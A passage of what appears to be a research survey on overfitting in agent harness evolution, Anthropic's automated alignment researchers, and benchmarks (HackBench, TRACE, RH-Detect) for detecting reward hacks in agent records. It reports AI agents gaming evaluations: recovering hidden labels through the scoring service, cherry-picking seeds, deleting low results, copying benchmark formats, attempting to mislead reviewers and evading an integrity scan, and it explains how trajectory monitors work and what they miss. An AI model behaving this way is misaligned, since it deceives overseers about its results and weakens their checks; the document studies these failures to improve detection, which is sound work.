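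In the first OfficeQA round, the chosen harness required the model to keep an explicit unit for every number in a calculation, and scored 8.2 points above the original. The challenger suspected that the harness relied on the usual position of units and notes, and proposed changing how search results present the text around tables. With that change, the harness scored 5.1 points below the original. None of the second-round candidates met the new constraint either, so CHASE returned to the original harness. In the third round, it found a harness that met the constraint and scored 4.1 points above the original.

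This case shows how CHASE differs from a reviewer that reads edits. Such a reviewer should approve the instruction about units, which Zhu and colleagues give as an example of a legitimate rule, but the gain from it depended on the format of the search results. They only conjecture that this was because of the position of the units. They also acknowledge that altering a benchmark can remove the gain from an edit that is reasonable but fragile.

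The table compares CHASE with two other methods. HarnessCompass uses the same kind of proposer as CHASE, with a fixed rule that edits must not be tied to particular tasks. HarnessEvolve selects edits using example solutions and validation tasks. Syn-Ledger is a set of artificial accounting tasks in which the researchers planted shortcuts, so they could also build a version without the shortcuts. OfficeQA Pro V2 uses a separate collection of documents.

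| Harness | Syn-Ledger | Syn-Ledger, shortcuts removed | OfficeQA | OfficeQA, altered | OfficeQA Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9% | 15.2% | 68.0% | 64.5% | 27.0% |
| HarnessCompass | 80.5% | 14.7% | 64.0% | 62.3% | 26.3% |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% | 69.3% | 67.1% | 24.1% |
| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% | 68.9% | 68.0% | 30.4% |

Syn-Ledger provides the clearest evidence. With the shortcuts available, HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points over the original harness and CHASE gained 5.3. Without them, HarnessEvolve gained only 3.0 points and CHASE gained 23.1. CHASE even beat a method that could select harnesses by their score on the shortcut-free version; that method scored 32.7%. This surprising result may reflect luck in the search, since the reported confidence intervals cover variation between tasks but not between repeated runs of the whole method.

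On Syn-Ledger, the original harness fell from 81.9% to 15.2% when the shortcuts disappeared, so the model was already exploiting them before any evolution. CHASE cannot detect this because it measures only gains over the original harness, and equal drops in both harnesses cancel out. CHASE's final harness still lost 49 points without the shortcuts.

The differences on OfficeQA are small, and most of the 95% intervals extend about nine points either way. The comparison on the altered version also favours CHASE, because CHASE had to pass that test during development. Its lead over HarnessEvolve on Pro V2 is more convincing because neither method had used those questions and the interval for the difference excludes zero. On 21 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, altering the benchmark reduced HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 to 3.8 points and CHASE's from 11.4 to 10.5.

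HarnessCompass scored below the original harness in every column, so its general rule against task-specific edits did not help here. Its developers designed it for SWE-bench Verified, and Zhu and colleagues adapted it to these tasks with a different model.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much of a harness's gain can depend on shortcuts. In the simplest case, one of the archived changes removes every shortcut. The limit is then the largest loss measured on the final test plus a margin of

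$$\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4m/\alpha)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of test questions, $m$ is the number of benchmarks in the archive including the released one, and the result holds with probability $1-\alpha/2$. With OfficeQA's 76 questions and two benchmarks, the margin at 95% confidence is about 68 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

### Harness evolution compared with more attempts

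A harness can also look better because the search gave the agent more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, from July 2026, compared harness evolution with simpler methods that were also allowed five attempts per task. Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one. Sequential refinement shows the agent its previous attempt before it tries again. The benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.

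Without test results to learn from, the agents solved 68.2% of tasks in a single attempt with the original harness, averaged over three models. Parallel sampling raised this to 72.3%, while harness evolution lowered it to 67.4%. With test results, harness evolution solved 79.0% of tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 82.0% for parallel sampling and 87.1% for sequential refinement.

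This comparison assigns the whole cost of the search to 89 tasks. Spreading that cost over thousands more tasks would make sense only if the harness also helped on new ones, and the average gain in the held-out experiment described earlier was zero. With two runs of 34 test tasks, the changes for individual models amount to about one attempt each, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

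Harness evolution did help in games. In the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how efficiently it acts compared with people. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could revise the memory, skills and tools in its harness as it played each game. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2. Some of the improvement came from tools the agents wrote, for example to compare two screens. On five longer games from the EdgeBench benchmark, the average rose from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

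These experiments show that rewriting a harness can be a better use of a fixed budget than repeated attempts, but they don't test whether a harness works outside the game in which the agent developed it. The researchers suggest that rewriting helped in the games because they were hard and unfamiliar and gave detailed feedback. Most solvable Terminal-Bench tasks need little more than a command line, so there is less for a new harness to improve.

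### Evo-Bench and its integrity scan

*Evo-Bench*, published in August 2026, provides the strongest evidence here that harness evolution can produce gains on held-out tasks. Nine models each evolved a harness for the same executor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using 160 validation tasks. The final test used 448 other tasks from the same five benchmarks. The harness evolved by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the executor's score from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 achieved with human-built harnesses.

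Most of this gain came from search tasks, where the score rose from 11.7 to 44.5. The original harness had only a command line and a way to submit an answer, so the proposer could make a large difference by adding tools to search the web and read pages. On office tasks, the score rose only from 38.4 to 41.6. The results probably overstate what harness evolution would achieve on an ordinary set of tasks, because the researchers selected tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher. Each model also had only one run.

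The proposers could see the expected answers to the validation tasks, so the researchers needed to prevent them from passing answers to the executor. The executor ran in a fresh workspace with a read-only copy of the harness and no answers or scoring files. The researchers also scanned everything that web and command-line tools returned for known patterns, flagging material that reached the executor but ignoring failed attempts to get it. They gave any confirmed case a score of zero.

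A pattern scan can miss answers that a model has reworded or encoded, so the third safeguard was a Codex-based audit of the full proposer and executor records from every run. It found that one model, MiniMax M3, had tried to evade the scan, and the researchers set the affected scores to zero. They report no recall or false positive rate for the audit, so it may have missed evasion by the other eight models.

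All three safeguards are designed to stop agents from obtaining or passing on protected information. They would not flag a table of likely object locations or a limit on patch size, since a proposer can write either without passing on any answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's harness, for example, detects the type of task and has separate instructions for each of the two office benchmarks. The held-out tasks come from those same benchmarks, so testing on them can't show whether these instructions would help with other office work.

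### When specialisation is legitimate

A developer could reply that a harness should fit its job, as with the clerk described earlier who handles Treasury bulletins every day. Even the rules that *Harness-Delta Attribution* counts as overfitting have sensible uses, since microwaves heat food in most kitchens and a software team that prefers small patches might want a warning about large ones.

Zhu and colleagues agree that harnesses should adapt to their documents and tools, but they object to gains that depend on a feature the task does not require and that nobody has promised to keep. If a tool's makers guarantee the name of a field in its output, a harness may rely on that name, but not on the order of the fields if that order could change. Likewise, a coding agent may learn how a project runs its tests, but it should not search the project's later history for the official fix. Some versions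 of SWE-bench Verified allowed this only because the benchmark's makers had left that history accessible.

To decide whether a rule is overfitted, someone has to specify which features of the benchmark will stay the same in real use, then test the harness with the other features changed. A reviewer with a written description of the intended use could at least identify the rules that depend on features not in that description.

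The verdict also depends on what the developer claims. The ALFWorld controller completes ALFWorld games quickly and with little compute, and a developer could honestly present it that way. It would be wrong to present its 93.3% as the planning ability of the small model, because the program never calls that model. It would also be wrong to claim that the controller can follow household instructions in general. The published code looks for the letters "heat" anywhere in the instruction, so a request to put wheat bread on the counter would also send the controller to the microwave.

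AHE's instruction for LiveMath is harder to classify. The audit attributes the entire 48.6-point gain to overfitting, and the researchers describe the instruction as telling the model to choose the special option without solving the problem. But the published extract tells the model to choose that option if a stronger true statement exists, which is what the option means. Opus 4.8 may previously have treated the option as filler, in which case the instruction corrected a real mistake. Adding the option to questions where a listed answer is already the strongest possible result would test this. A model that follows the extract would reject the option there, while one that has learned to pick it automatically would get those questions wrong. CHASE's validity checks do not currently allow new content, so it could not make this change to OfficeQA-style tasks.

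## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The agents in the previous section rewrote the code around a fixed model. In two studies Anthropic published in 2026, Claude agents instead invented methods for training other models, ran the experiments and built on whatever scored well. Anthropic calls these agents automated alignment researchers, alignment being the work of making AI systems behave as intended. The first study relied on carefully built tests, and the agents found several ways around them. The second added automated reviewers before and after scoring, along with checks that need no reviewer.

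### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose a problem that stands in for a future one, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels a set of examples and makes many mistakes. A stronger model then has to learn the task without seeing the correct labels. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

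$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $a$ is accuracy on test data and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

The researchers built three binary classification tasks: judging which of two chat replies is better, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in separate sandboxes and shared their findings in a forum. The agents sent predictions to a scoring service, which returned the PGR. The researchers removed the correct labels from the sandboxes but did not limit the number of submissions.

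On the chat task, two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days (800 agent-hours in total). Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000.

### Four unforeseen hacks

Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to exploit. In the coding data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not guess the label from the difficulty. The agents still found four kinds of hack that none of the researchers had predicted:

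- **Dataset shortcuts.** In the maths data, the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one. In the coding data, an agent worked out how to group programs by the language model that had written them, then identified the groups with more correct programs.
- **Cherry-picked seeds.** A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.
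- **Recovered test labels.** Agents used the scoring service to work out some of the hidden labels.
- **Running the code.** Agents wrote unit tests for the programs they were supposed to judge and took the labels from the results.

The last of these is a sensible way to tell good code from bad. It counts as a hack here because it uses neither the weak model's labels nor the strong model's abilities, so it gives no information about the research question. A reviewer would have to know that question to recognize the problem.

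The researchers patched the environment, but the agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same hacks.

### Why out-of-distribution tests missed the shortcuts

Each task had a second test set that differed from the training data. An overfitted method should do badly on such an out-of-distribution test, but the maths and coding methods that exploited shortcuts did well on it too.

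The likely reason is that the researchers changed the questions in the second test set but built it the same way as the earlier data. In maths, the new problems came from AIME, an American competition. Suppose a problem comes with ten proposed solutions, six of which give the answer 42. A program that labels those six correct and the other four incorrect will often be right without doing any maths, whether the problem comes from AIME or the training data. In coding, the new problems were harder ones from the same collection. If the same language models wrote the programs for both sets, the better models probably still wrote more of the correct ones. These tests therefore had the same weakness as LiveMath's held-out questions, which contained the same telltale option as the search questions.

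Wen and colleagues used only the chat task for the main search because they considered it more resistant to hacking. They acknowledge that unlimited scoring still effectively turned the test set into a validation set, so part of the 0.97 may be luck. As a stronger test, they applied two methods found on the chat task to maths and coding, allowing changes to settings such as the learning rate but not to the method itself. The best method worked on both. The other, which depends on the strong model's untrained predictions, worked on maths but failed on coding, where those predictions were much worse.

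Wen and colleagues also tried one method with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's training system. The method uses the strong model's own preference between the two replies to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, then trains on the corrected labels. It had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat task. On production data, the best version improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, a change within the noise. The strong model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they measured these preferences badly, since they tried only one way of asking for them. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the methods cannot transfer, but the study has no evidence that they do transfer at that scale. The researchers recommend searching on several datasets at once and testing the resulting methods on new ones.

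### The second study and its score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) follows much of this advice. In the study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

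A method in this study is a program that trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. One method against sycophancy, for example, prompts the model with a question and then challenges its answer with "Are you sure?". It has the model write two replies, one that keeps the original answer and one that abandons it, and trains the model to prefer the first.

Three to five public benchmarks measured each kind of misbehaviour. If the untrained model scores $s_0$ on a benchmark and the trained model scores $s$, the method closes a fraction $c$ of the gap to a perfect score, and its overall score $S$ is the geometric mean over the $n$ benchmarks:

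$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}, \qquad S = (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}.$$

A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on each of two others has an arithmetic mean of 33% but a geometric mean of only 20%. A method that leaves any benchmark unchanged or worse scores zero. This discourages overfitting to one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

### Two reviewers before training

Before training starts, the agent writes a short paper that describes the method and the data and explains why the method should work. The system freezes this text, so the agent cannot change the explanation after seeing the score. Two automated reviewers then examine the submission.

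The first, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and applies three rules:

1. The training data must not be distilled from the agent itself or from any frontier model.
2. The method must not use benchmark or evaluation data in any form.
3. No model larger than the target may generate data.

The first and third rules prevent the agent from passing on a stronger model's good behaviour instead of finding a method that works without one. The second rule covers both verbatim and paraphrased test items.

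The second reviewer compares the code with the paper. It rejects the method if the code does something materially different or if the paper omits a detail needed to reproduce the result. In the sycophancy example, it should object if the code also trains on a dataset that the paper doesn't mention.

Approval applies only to the exact code the reviewers read. If the agent changes the code, it needs a new approval, and the scoring program rejects any method without one. This prevents an agent from submitting harmless code for review and then running something else.

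The two reviewers check where the data comes from and whether the description is honest, and they can answer both questions from the code. They don't have to judge whether the method will generalise. The second rule is harder to apply than the other two because the agents know the names of the public benchmarks and may remember their contents from training. An agent can write examples in the style of a benchmark without opening a file, so the reviewer has to decide when a general example of social pressure becomes an imitation of a test item.

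### Isolated data and the capability check

The scoring program runs under a separate user account, and the operating system stops the agents from reading the held-out data. The agents submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions and get back only aggregate scores, which makes the scoring service much harder to probe than in the first study. Each agent's briefing does not name the held-out benchmark.

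An experiment described below shows that an agent can overfit a benchmark without ever seeing the test examples. The agent receives a score after every attempt and can learn what raises it. Chen and colleagues argue that isolating an agent from the test examples makes overfitting impossible, but isolation only prevents the agent from copying the answers.

The system also checks that safety training has not damaged the model's other abilities. It tests each trained model on a fixed set of 300 MMLU questions (general knowledge), 200 GSM8K problems (school maths) and 200 IFEval prompts (following precise instructions). A model fails if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three lies entirely below the untrained model's interval.

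This test is lenient. If the untrained model gets 80% of 200 questions right, its interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%. The trained model's score would have to fall to about 68% for its whole interval to lie below 74.5%. Chen and colleagues estimate that the check generally misses drops of less than 11 to 13 points, and say it rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

Their results include several losses of this size. The selected method lowered the IFEval score in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The method selected in the reward hacking run also lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but a fall in all ten runs suggests that the training made the models worse at following instructions. Both models answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question would probably detect smaller losses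 without extra testing.

A search for the highest score also tends to make a model worse in other ways, up to the limit a check allows. In a separate experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers added a check for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The best accepted method scored 21.6 on a combined safety measure and only just met the limit. Another method scored 48.0, but the check rejected it because the model refused too much. Neither pre-training reviewer had a rule against over-refusal, since a method can make a model refuse nearly everything with honest code and permitted data.

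### Cheating found in the trajectories

After each run, an automated reviewer examined the agents' full trajectories. The trajectories were too long to read at once, so the system split them into chunks. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each chunk for suspicion from 1 to 5, and a single rating of 4 or higher flagged the whole trajectory. A 4 meant a clear attempt to cheat, even if the agent later abandoned it. An agent that considered a shortcut but rejected it got a 3. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each flagged trajectory in full to confirm the finding.

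This process confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 trajectories, or 2.4%:

| Kind of cheating | Trajectories | Do the pre-training rules cover it? | Reached the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the same model again for a lucky score | 26 | No | 1 |
| Copying a benchmark's format in the training data | 10 | Yes | 0 |
| Trying to mislead the reviewer | 8 | Yes | 0 |

The counts add up to 44 because some trajectories belong to more than one category. The one that reached the top three on its leaderboard was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well. None of the 39 became the method the researchers reported.

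The re-runs directly show selection overfitting. One agent called the process "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If repeated scores of the same model have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five will on average be about 3.5 points too high, and the best of ten about 4.6. The code does not change between runs, but the trajectory shows both the repetition and the reason for it.

An agent that tries five trivial variations of a method breaks no rule, but it gains almost as much from luck as one that runs a single method five times. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the top score on each leaderboard is the best of roughly 150 noisy results, so it is biased upwards. Removing the 26 re-runs does not correct this bias.

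### A detection rate, not a prevalence

The 2.4% figure is the share of trajectories in which the reviewers found cheating. The true share depends on how much they missed. If all 39 findings are correct and the trajectory review caught 90% of cases (a recall of 90%), there were about 43 cases, or 2.7%. If it caught 50%, there were 78 (4.9%), and if it caught 25%, there were 156 (9.7%). Chen and colleagues do not report the trajectory review's recall, and they did not plant hacks to measure it, though other researchers have done so with similar reviewers. They also do not report how many trajectories Sonnet 5 flagged before Opus 4.8 confirmed the 39, so the rate of false alarms at the first stage is unknown.

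Even less is known about the accuracy of the two reviewers that act before training, because the study reports neither their rejection rate nor their miss rate. The closest figures come from a side experiment on jailbreaks, in which agents proposed 1,188 methods and the system trained and scored 453. The other 735 may include rejected methods, but also methods that crashed, ran out of time or were replaced by a revised version. Of the methods scored, 405 passed the capability and over-refusal checks, but that figure does not measure the reviewers' accuracy.

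The researchers could probably get a partial estimate from their existing records. Some of the trajectories that involved format copying or attempts to mislead may contain methods that the earlier reviewers approved, and each of those would be a confirmed miss. This count would omit any cheating that escaped both stages, which could easily happen because Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents, reviewed their code and confirmed the cheating. If the model treats a questionable practice as acceptable, it may use it as an agent, approve it in review and clear it at the confirmation stage.

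Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the review caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, but it adds that this may not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues also caution that their agents were not strongly trying to evade detection. A model more intent on a high score might manipulate the evaluation or overfit the held-out data, and might leave less evidence in its reasoning. Even if the 2.4% figure is accurate for this model, it can't be assumed to apply to one like that.

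### What the other tests add

The evidence that the methods work comes from tests of the trained models and does not depend on the reviewers' accuracy. On the search benchmarks, the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking by the small model) of the gap. In all ten cases, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark.

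The held-out benchmarks vary in how independent they are of the data used in the search. Chen and colleagues required each one to test the same kind of misbehaviour in a different domain or in fresh scenarios. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the held-out test used a different dataset and involved tools. For power seeking, the test used new games from a benchmark that the agents had already used. When a test comes from the same benchmark, the same shortcut is more likely to work on both the test and the search data, as happened in the weak-to-strong study.

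A further experiment tested what happens when the agents have only one benchmark to improve on. A method against prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark used for the search. On three others, the results were as follows:

| Benchmark | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent, the held-out benchmark in the main study | 69.4% |

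Results on the other two benchmarks show that the method did not generalise very well, although testing on InjecAgent alone would have suggested that it did. A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams each optimised for a different benchmark, and every team improved on its own, but the winning methods had an average effect close to zero on the benchmarks their team had not used.

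These experiments are also the best evidence on whether the reviewers' approval meant that a method would generalise. The study describes no change to the review rules for them, so the reviewers had presumably approved the winning methods, which used permitted data and matched their descriptions. The methods still overfitted to one benchmark. The better generalisation in the main runs therefore seems to come from searching on several benchmarks at once rather than from the review.

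The researchers also audited the trained models with Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model invents scenarios and talks to the target over several turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. Nothing in the main runs had been selected by its Petri score, so this was a cleaner test than the held-out benchmark, which the researchers had used to choose among the leading methods. Models trained with the chosen methods scored better than the untrained models for almost every kind of misbehaviour and conversation length. The gains also carried over when the researchers reran the methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, which is evidence that the methods do not depend on quirks of one small model. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so the Petri scores also depend on a model's judgement.

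Petri also gives a hint of overfitting near the top of the leaderboards. For two kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers audited methods from different ranks:

| Method's rank on the leaderboard | Deception, Petri score | Prompt injection, Petri score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

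Almost all the improvement came between the bottom and middling methods. For deception, the winning method was no better than the middling one, despite its higher benchmark score. The later gains may have been specific to the benchmarks, or the small models may have been close to the best they could learn in 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues also think returns may be continuing more slowly. Four methods per case are too few to decide between these explanations.

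In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Here Petri supplied the score that the agent was trying to raise, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test. The same score was used to pick the best attempt, so comparing the 65% with the released model's result requires a separate evaluation that was used neither by the agent nor to pick that attempt.

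## Finding hacks in agents' records: HackBench and other detection tests

Anthropic's study did not establish how much cheating its trajectory review missed. In 2026 researchers published four tests that measure how much reviewers miss, using records where the locations of the hacks are already known. The results depend heavily on the kind of hack, the length of the record, and the honest work the reviewer has to distinguish from hacking.

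### Why the final files may not be enough

Suppose an agent has to report a training method's average accuracy over several runs. Its five runs score 81, 83, 80, 86 and 80, an average of 82. It then deletes the three lowest results and reports 84.5, the average of the other two. The two remaining result files are genuine and the calculation is correct, so a scoring program that recomputes the average from those files will confirm the reported figure. Only the trajectory shows the other three runs and the command that deleted their results.

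*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point more formally. A scoring program computes the reward from the final state of the agent's environment. An honest history and a dishonest one can end in the same state, so the reward alone can't show how the agent obtained it.

### How Li and colleagues built HackBench

HackBench, the benchmark in that paper, contains 169 trajectories of agents doing machine-learning research, and every one includes a hack. The agents, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, used a command line to work on 13 tasks, including training a language model on a fixed compute budget and a version of Anthropic's weak-to-strong problem.

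Li and colleagues could not collect enough natural hacks, because agents rarely hacked when the instructions forbade it, and the hacks they attempted were of only a few types, such as invented results and hand-picked random seeds. The benchmark has 41 trajectories with natural hacks. To find them, GPT-5.6 Sol read each transcript in eight chunks and picked out candidates, which people then audited. The other 128 trajectories contain planted hacks, based on a taxonomy of eight categories. The last column of this table matches each category to the closest of this report's six kinds of fault.

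| Category | Example | Closest kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Write result files with a perfect score | Tampering |
| Grader hijack | Edit the scoring code to keep the best seed instead of the mean | Tampering |
| Label leakage | Add the test set to the training data | Verbatim answer, stored in the weights |
| Omission | Report the best checkpoint when the task requires the final one | Selection overfitting |
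| Synthetic substitution | Replace the required evaluation model with a smaller one | Tampering |
| Skipping the work | Present cached predictions from earlier methods as a new method | Fetching |
| Overfitting | Force predictions to match the known balance of classes in the test set | Benchmark-specific shortcut |
| Measurement exploit | Return dummy text during a speed test | Benchmark-specific shortcut |

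In the five-run example, suppose command 140 completes the fifth run in an honest trajectory. To plant a hack, GLM-5.2 inserts a new command 141 that deletes the three lowest results. It then edits every later output that the deletion would have changed, so file listings show two results and the average becomes 84.5. It leaves the original commands and all unrelated outputs unchanged. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 check that the inserted command is a hack and that the later outputs are consistent with it. If they disagree, a person decides.

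The reviewer under test receives the task instructions and the whole transcript, with every command numbered. It must return the numbers of exactly those commands that carry out the hack. In the example, the right answer is 141. A reviewer that returns 141, 142 and 150 has a recall of 100% but a precision of 33%, so its F1 score is 0.5. A reviewer that returns only 142, the command that calculates the average, scores zero, although a person who looked there would probably notice the deletion one line earlier. This makes the scores lower than they would be if the reviewer only had to say whether a transcript contained a hack.

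The median transcript is over a million characters long and has 264 commands, while the median number of hacking commands is one.

### Scores by reviewer model

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7% | 54.6% | 52.5% |
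| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 57.9% | 50.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7% | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

Newer models did better than their predecessors. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in both recall and precision, while GPT-5.6 Sol found more of the hacking commands than GPT-5.5 with about the same precision. The worst detector was GLM-5.2, which was also the model that planted the hacks.

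Opus 4.8 also confirmed the cheating in Anthropic's study, but its 54.6% recall here can't be used to correct Anthropic's count because the tasks differed. Anthropic's reviewers first read the trajectories in chunks, and they had to identify cheating trajectories rather than exact commands. Still, the figure shows this model can miss a lot in a long record.

Li and colleagues publish one set of scores per model, without separate results for the eight categories or for planted and natural hacks. Readers can learn little from the overall scores about how well a model detects natural hacks, because there are so few of them. Opus 5's average recall of 72.6% could mean that it found none of the natural hacks and 96% of the planted ones, or all of the natural hacks and 64% of the planted ones. The natural hacks may also be easier to detect than usual, because the benchmark includes only those that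 GPT-5.6 Sol had already detected.

Every trajectory in HackBench contains a hack, so the benchmark can't measure how often a reviewer would flag an honest agent. Its precision figures cover only false flags within those trajectories.

Recognizing some of the hacks also requires knowledge that the reviewer may not have. In one task, a model watches ten frames of moving digits and predicts the next ten. Most of each frame is black, so an almost black prediction can score better than one that draws the digits but puts one slightly out of place. One agent saved a "ZeroPredictor" that exploited this. The researchers identified such exploits by studying the scoring code, but the reviewer sees that code only if the agent opened it.

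Other cases are debatable. In a task about learning new image classes without forgetting old ones, an agent can freeze a pretrained model and classify each image by comparing it with the average of each class. This scores about as well as a published method, although the model learns nothing that it could forget. A researcher could fairly report this as a strong baseline, but presenting it as progress on forgetting would be misleading.

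### Showing the reviewer several trajectories

A reviewer might find a hack more easily if it could compare the trajectory with others. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this with a dataset called TRACE, unrelated to the truncated-reasoning method of the same name. It contains 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, averaging about 26 messages each, and 249 of them are honest. The hacks cover 54 subcategories, such as changing tests, hard-coding values and raising a time limit instead of making the code faster.

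Claude Opus 4.5 generated the trajectories. For the honest ones, it wrote situations that resembled a particular hack but did not contain it. Three software engineers then reviewed the results and accepted about 81% of them.

The reviewer received either one trajectory or a group of five or ten. The groups mimic how GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, generates several attempts at each task. Deshpande and colleagues also varied the share of honest trajectories from 25% to 90%. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% on single trajectories and 63% on groups. Detection was also better when more of the trajectories in a group were honest.

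The paper defines the detection rate as the average of two F1 scores, one for hacks and one for honest work, so it is not the same as recall. With equal numbers of each, random guessing would score about 50%, so 45% is a very poor result. A reviewer that approved nearly everything could score this low.

Models had more trouble with hacks that depend on the task's meaning than with hacks visible in the code's form, while people did well on both. Comparing attempts may help because several honest ones show what normal work on the task looks like. If so, it should help least when most agents exploit the same flaw, because the hack then looks normal. In the LiveMath case, all three frameworks found the same telltale answer option, so a reviewer comparing their harnesses with each other would have had no honest version to contrast them with.

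The amount of text a model can read at once also limits how many trajectories it can review together. Deshpande and colleagues stopped at ten per group because several models could read only 200,000 tokens. The median HackBench transcript alone would probably exceed that limit.

### Scores by kind of hack

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines data from eleven public datasets, including TRACE, into a common format with six categories of behaviour. Its main test uses 5,021 responses from six of the datasets. The reviewer reads one response at a time and estimates the probability that it is a hack. The table gives the share of correct verdicts across both hacks and honest responses, using a 50% cut-off.

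| Reviewer | Reward tampering | Style gaming | Evaluation gaming | Environment exploitation | Deception | False positive rate, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.7% | 94.7% | 91.7% | 67.4% | 92.1% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 99.1% | 95.3% | 90.5% | 72.1% | 90.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | 91.3% | 86.8% | 72.1% | 90.6% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 98.2% | 90.8% | 78.8% | 53.7% | 89.8% | 6.2% |
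| GPT-5 Nano | 57.8% | 66.2% | 85.6% | 79.1% | 90.4% | 35.3% |
| Largest number of cases | 334 | 2,261 | 1,976 | 43 | 407 | 5,021 |

Style gaming means padding an answer with whatever raises its score, such as positive words in a recommendation letter. Evaluation gaming includes hard-coding answers and altering tests. Environment exploitation includes changing time limits or the program that runs the tests.

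All 334 reward tampering cases come from one arithmetic game in which agents could rewrite the test file. The dataset labels a response as a hack if the new file lacks one particular check. The near-perfect scores for reward tampering therefore show only that most reviewers can recognise this one trick. Environment exploitation has at most 43 cases, so its scores are imprecise.

The four stronger reviewers in the table were 88% to 96% accurate on the four simpler datasets, but only 76% to 83% accurate on TRACE and on MALT, a set of agent trajectories from METR. Their recall was 25 to 28 points lower on those two. Both contain long records of agents using tools, but they also differ from the other datasets in their tasks, labels and mix of hacks, so Quan and colleagues can't attribute the drop to length alone. They excluded 153 MALT responses that exceeded 32,000 tokens, so these results don't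 cover the longest records.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 82.5% on TRACE and MALT combined, so it must have been right on at least 68% of TRACE, even if it made no mistakes on MALT. This is much better than GPT-5.2's result on single trajectories, although Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model. The two studies gave their reviewers different instructions, and models released after TRACE may have trained on it. Either could explain the difference, so a detection score reflects the whole set-up and not just the model.

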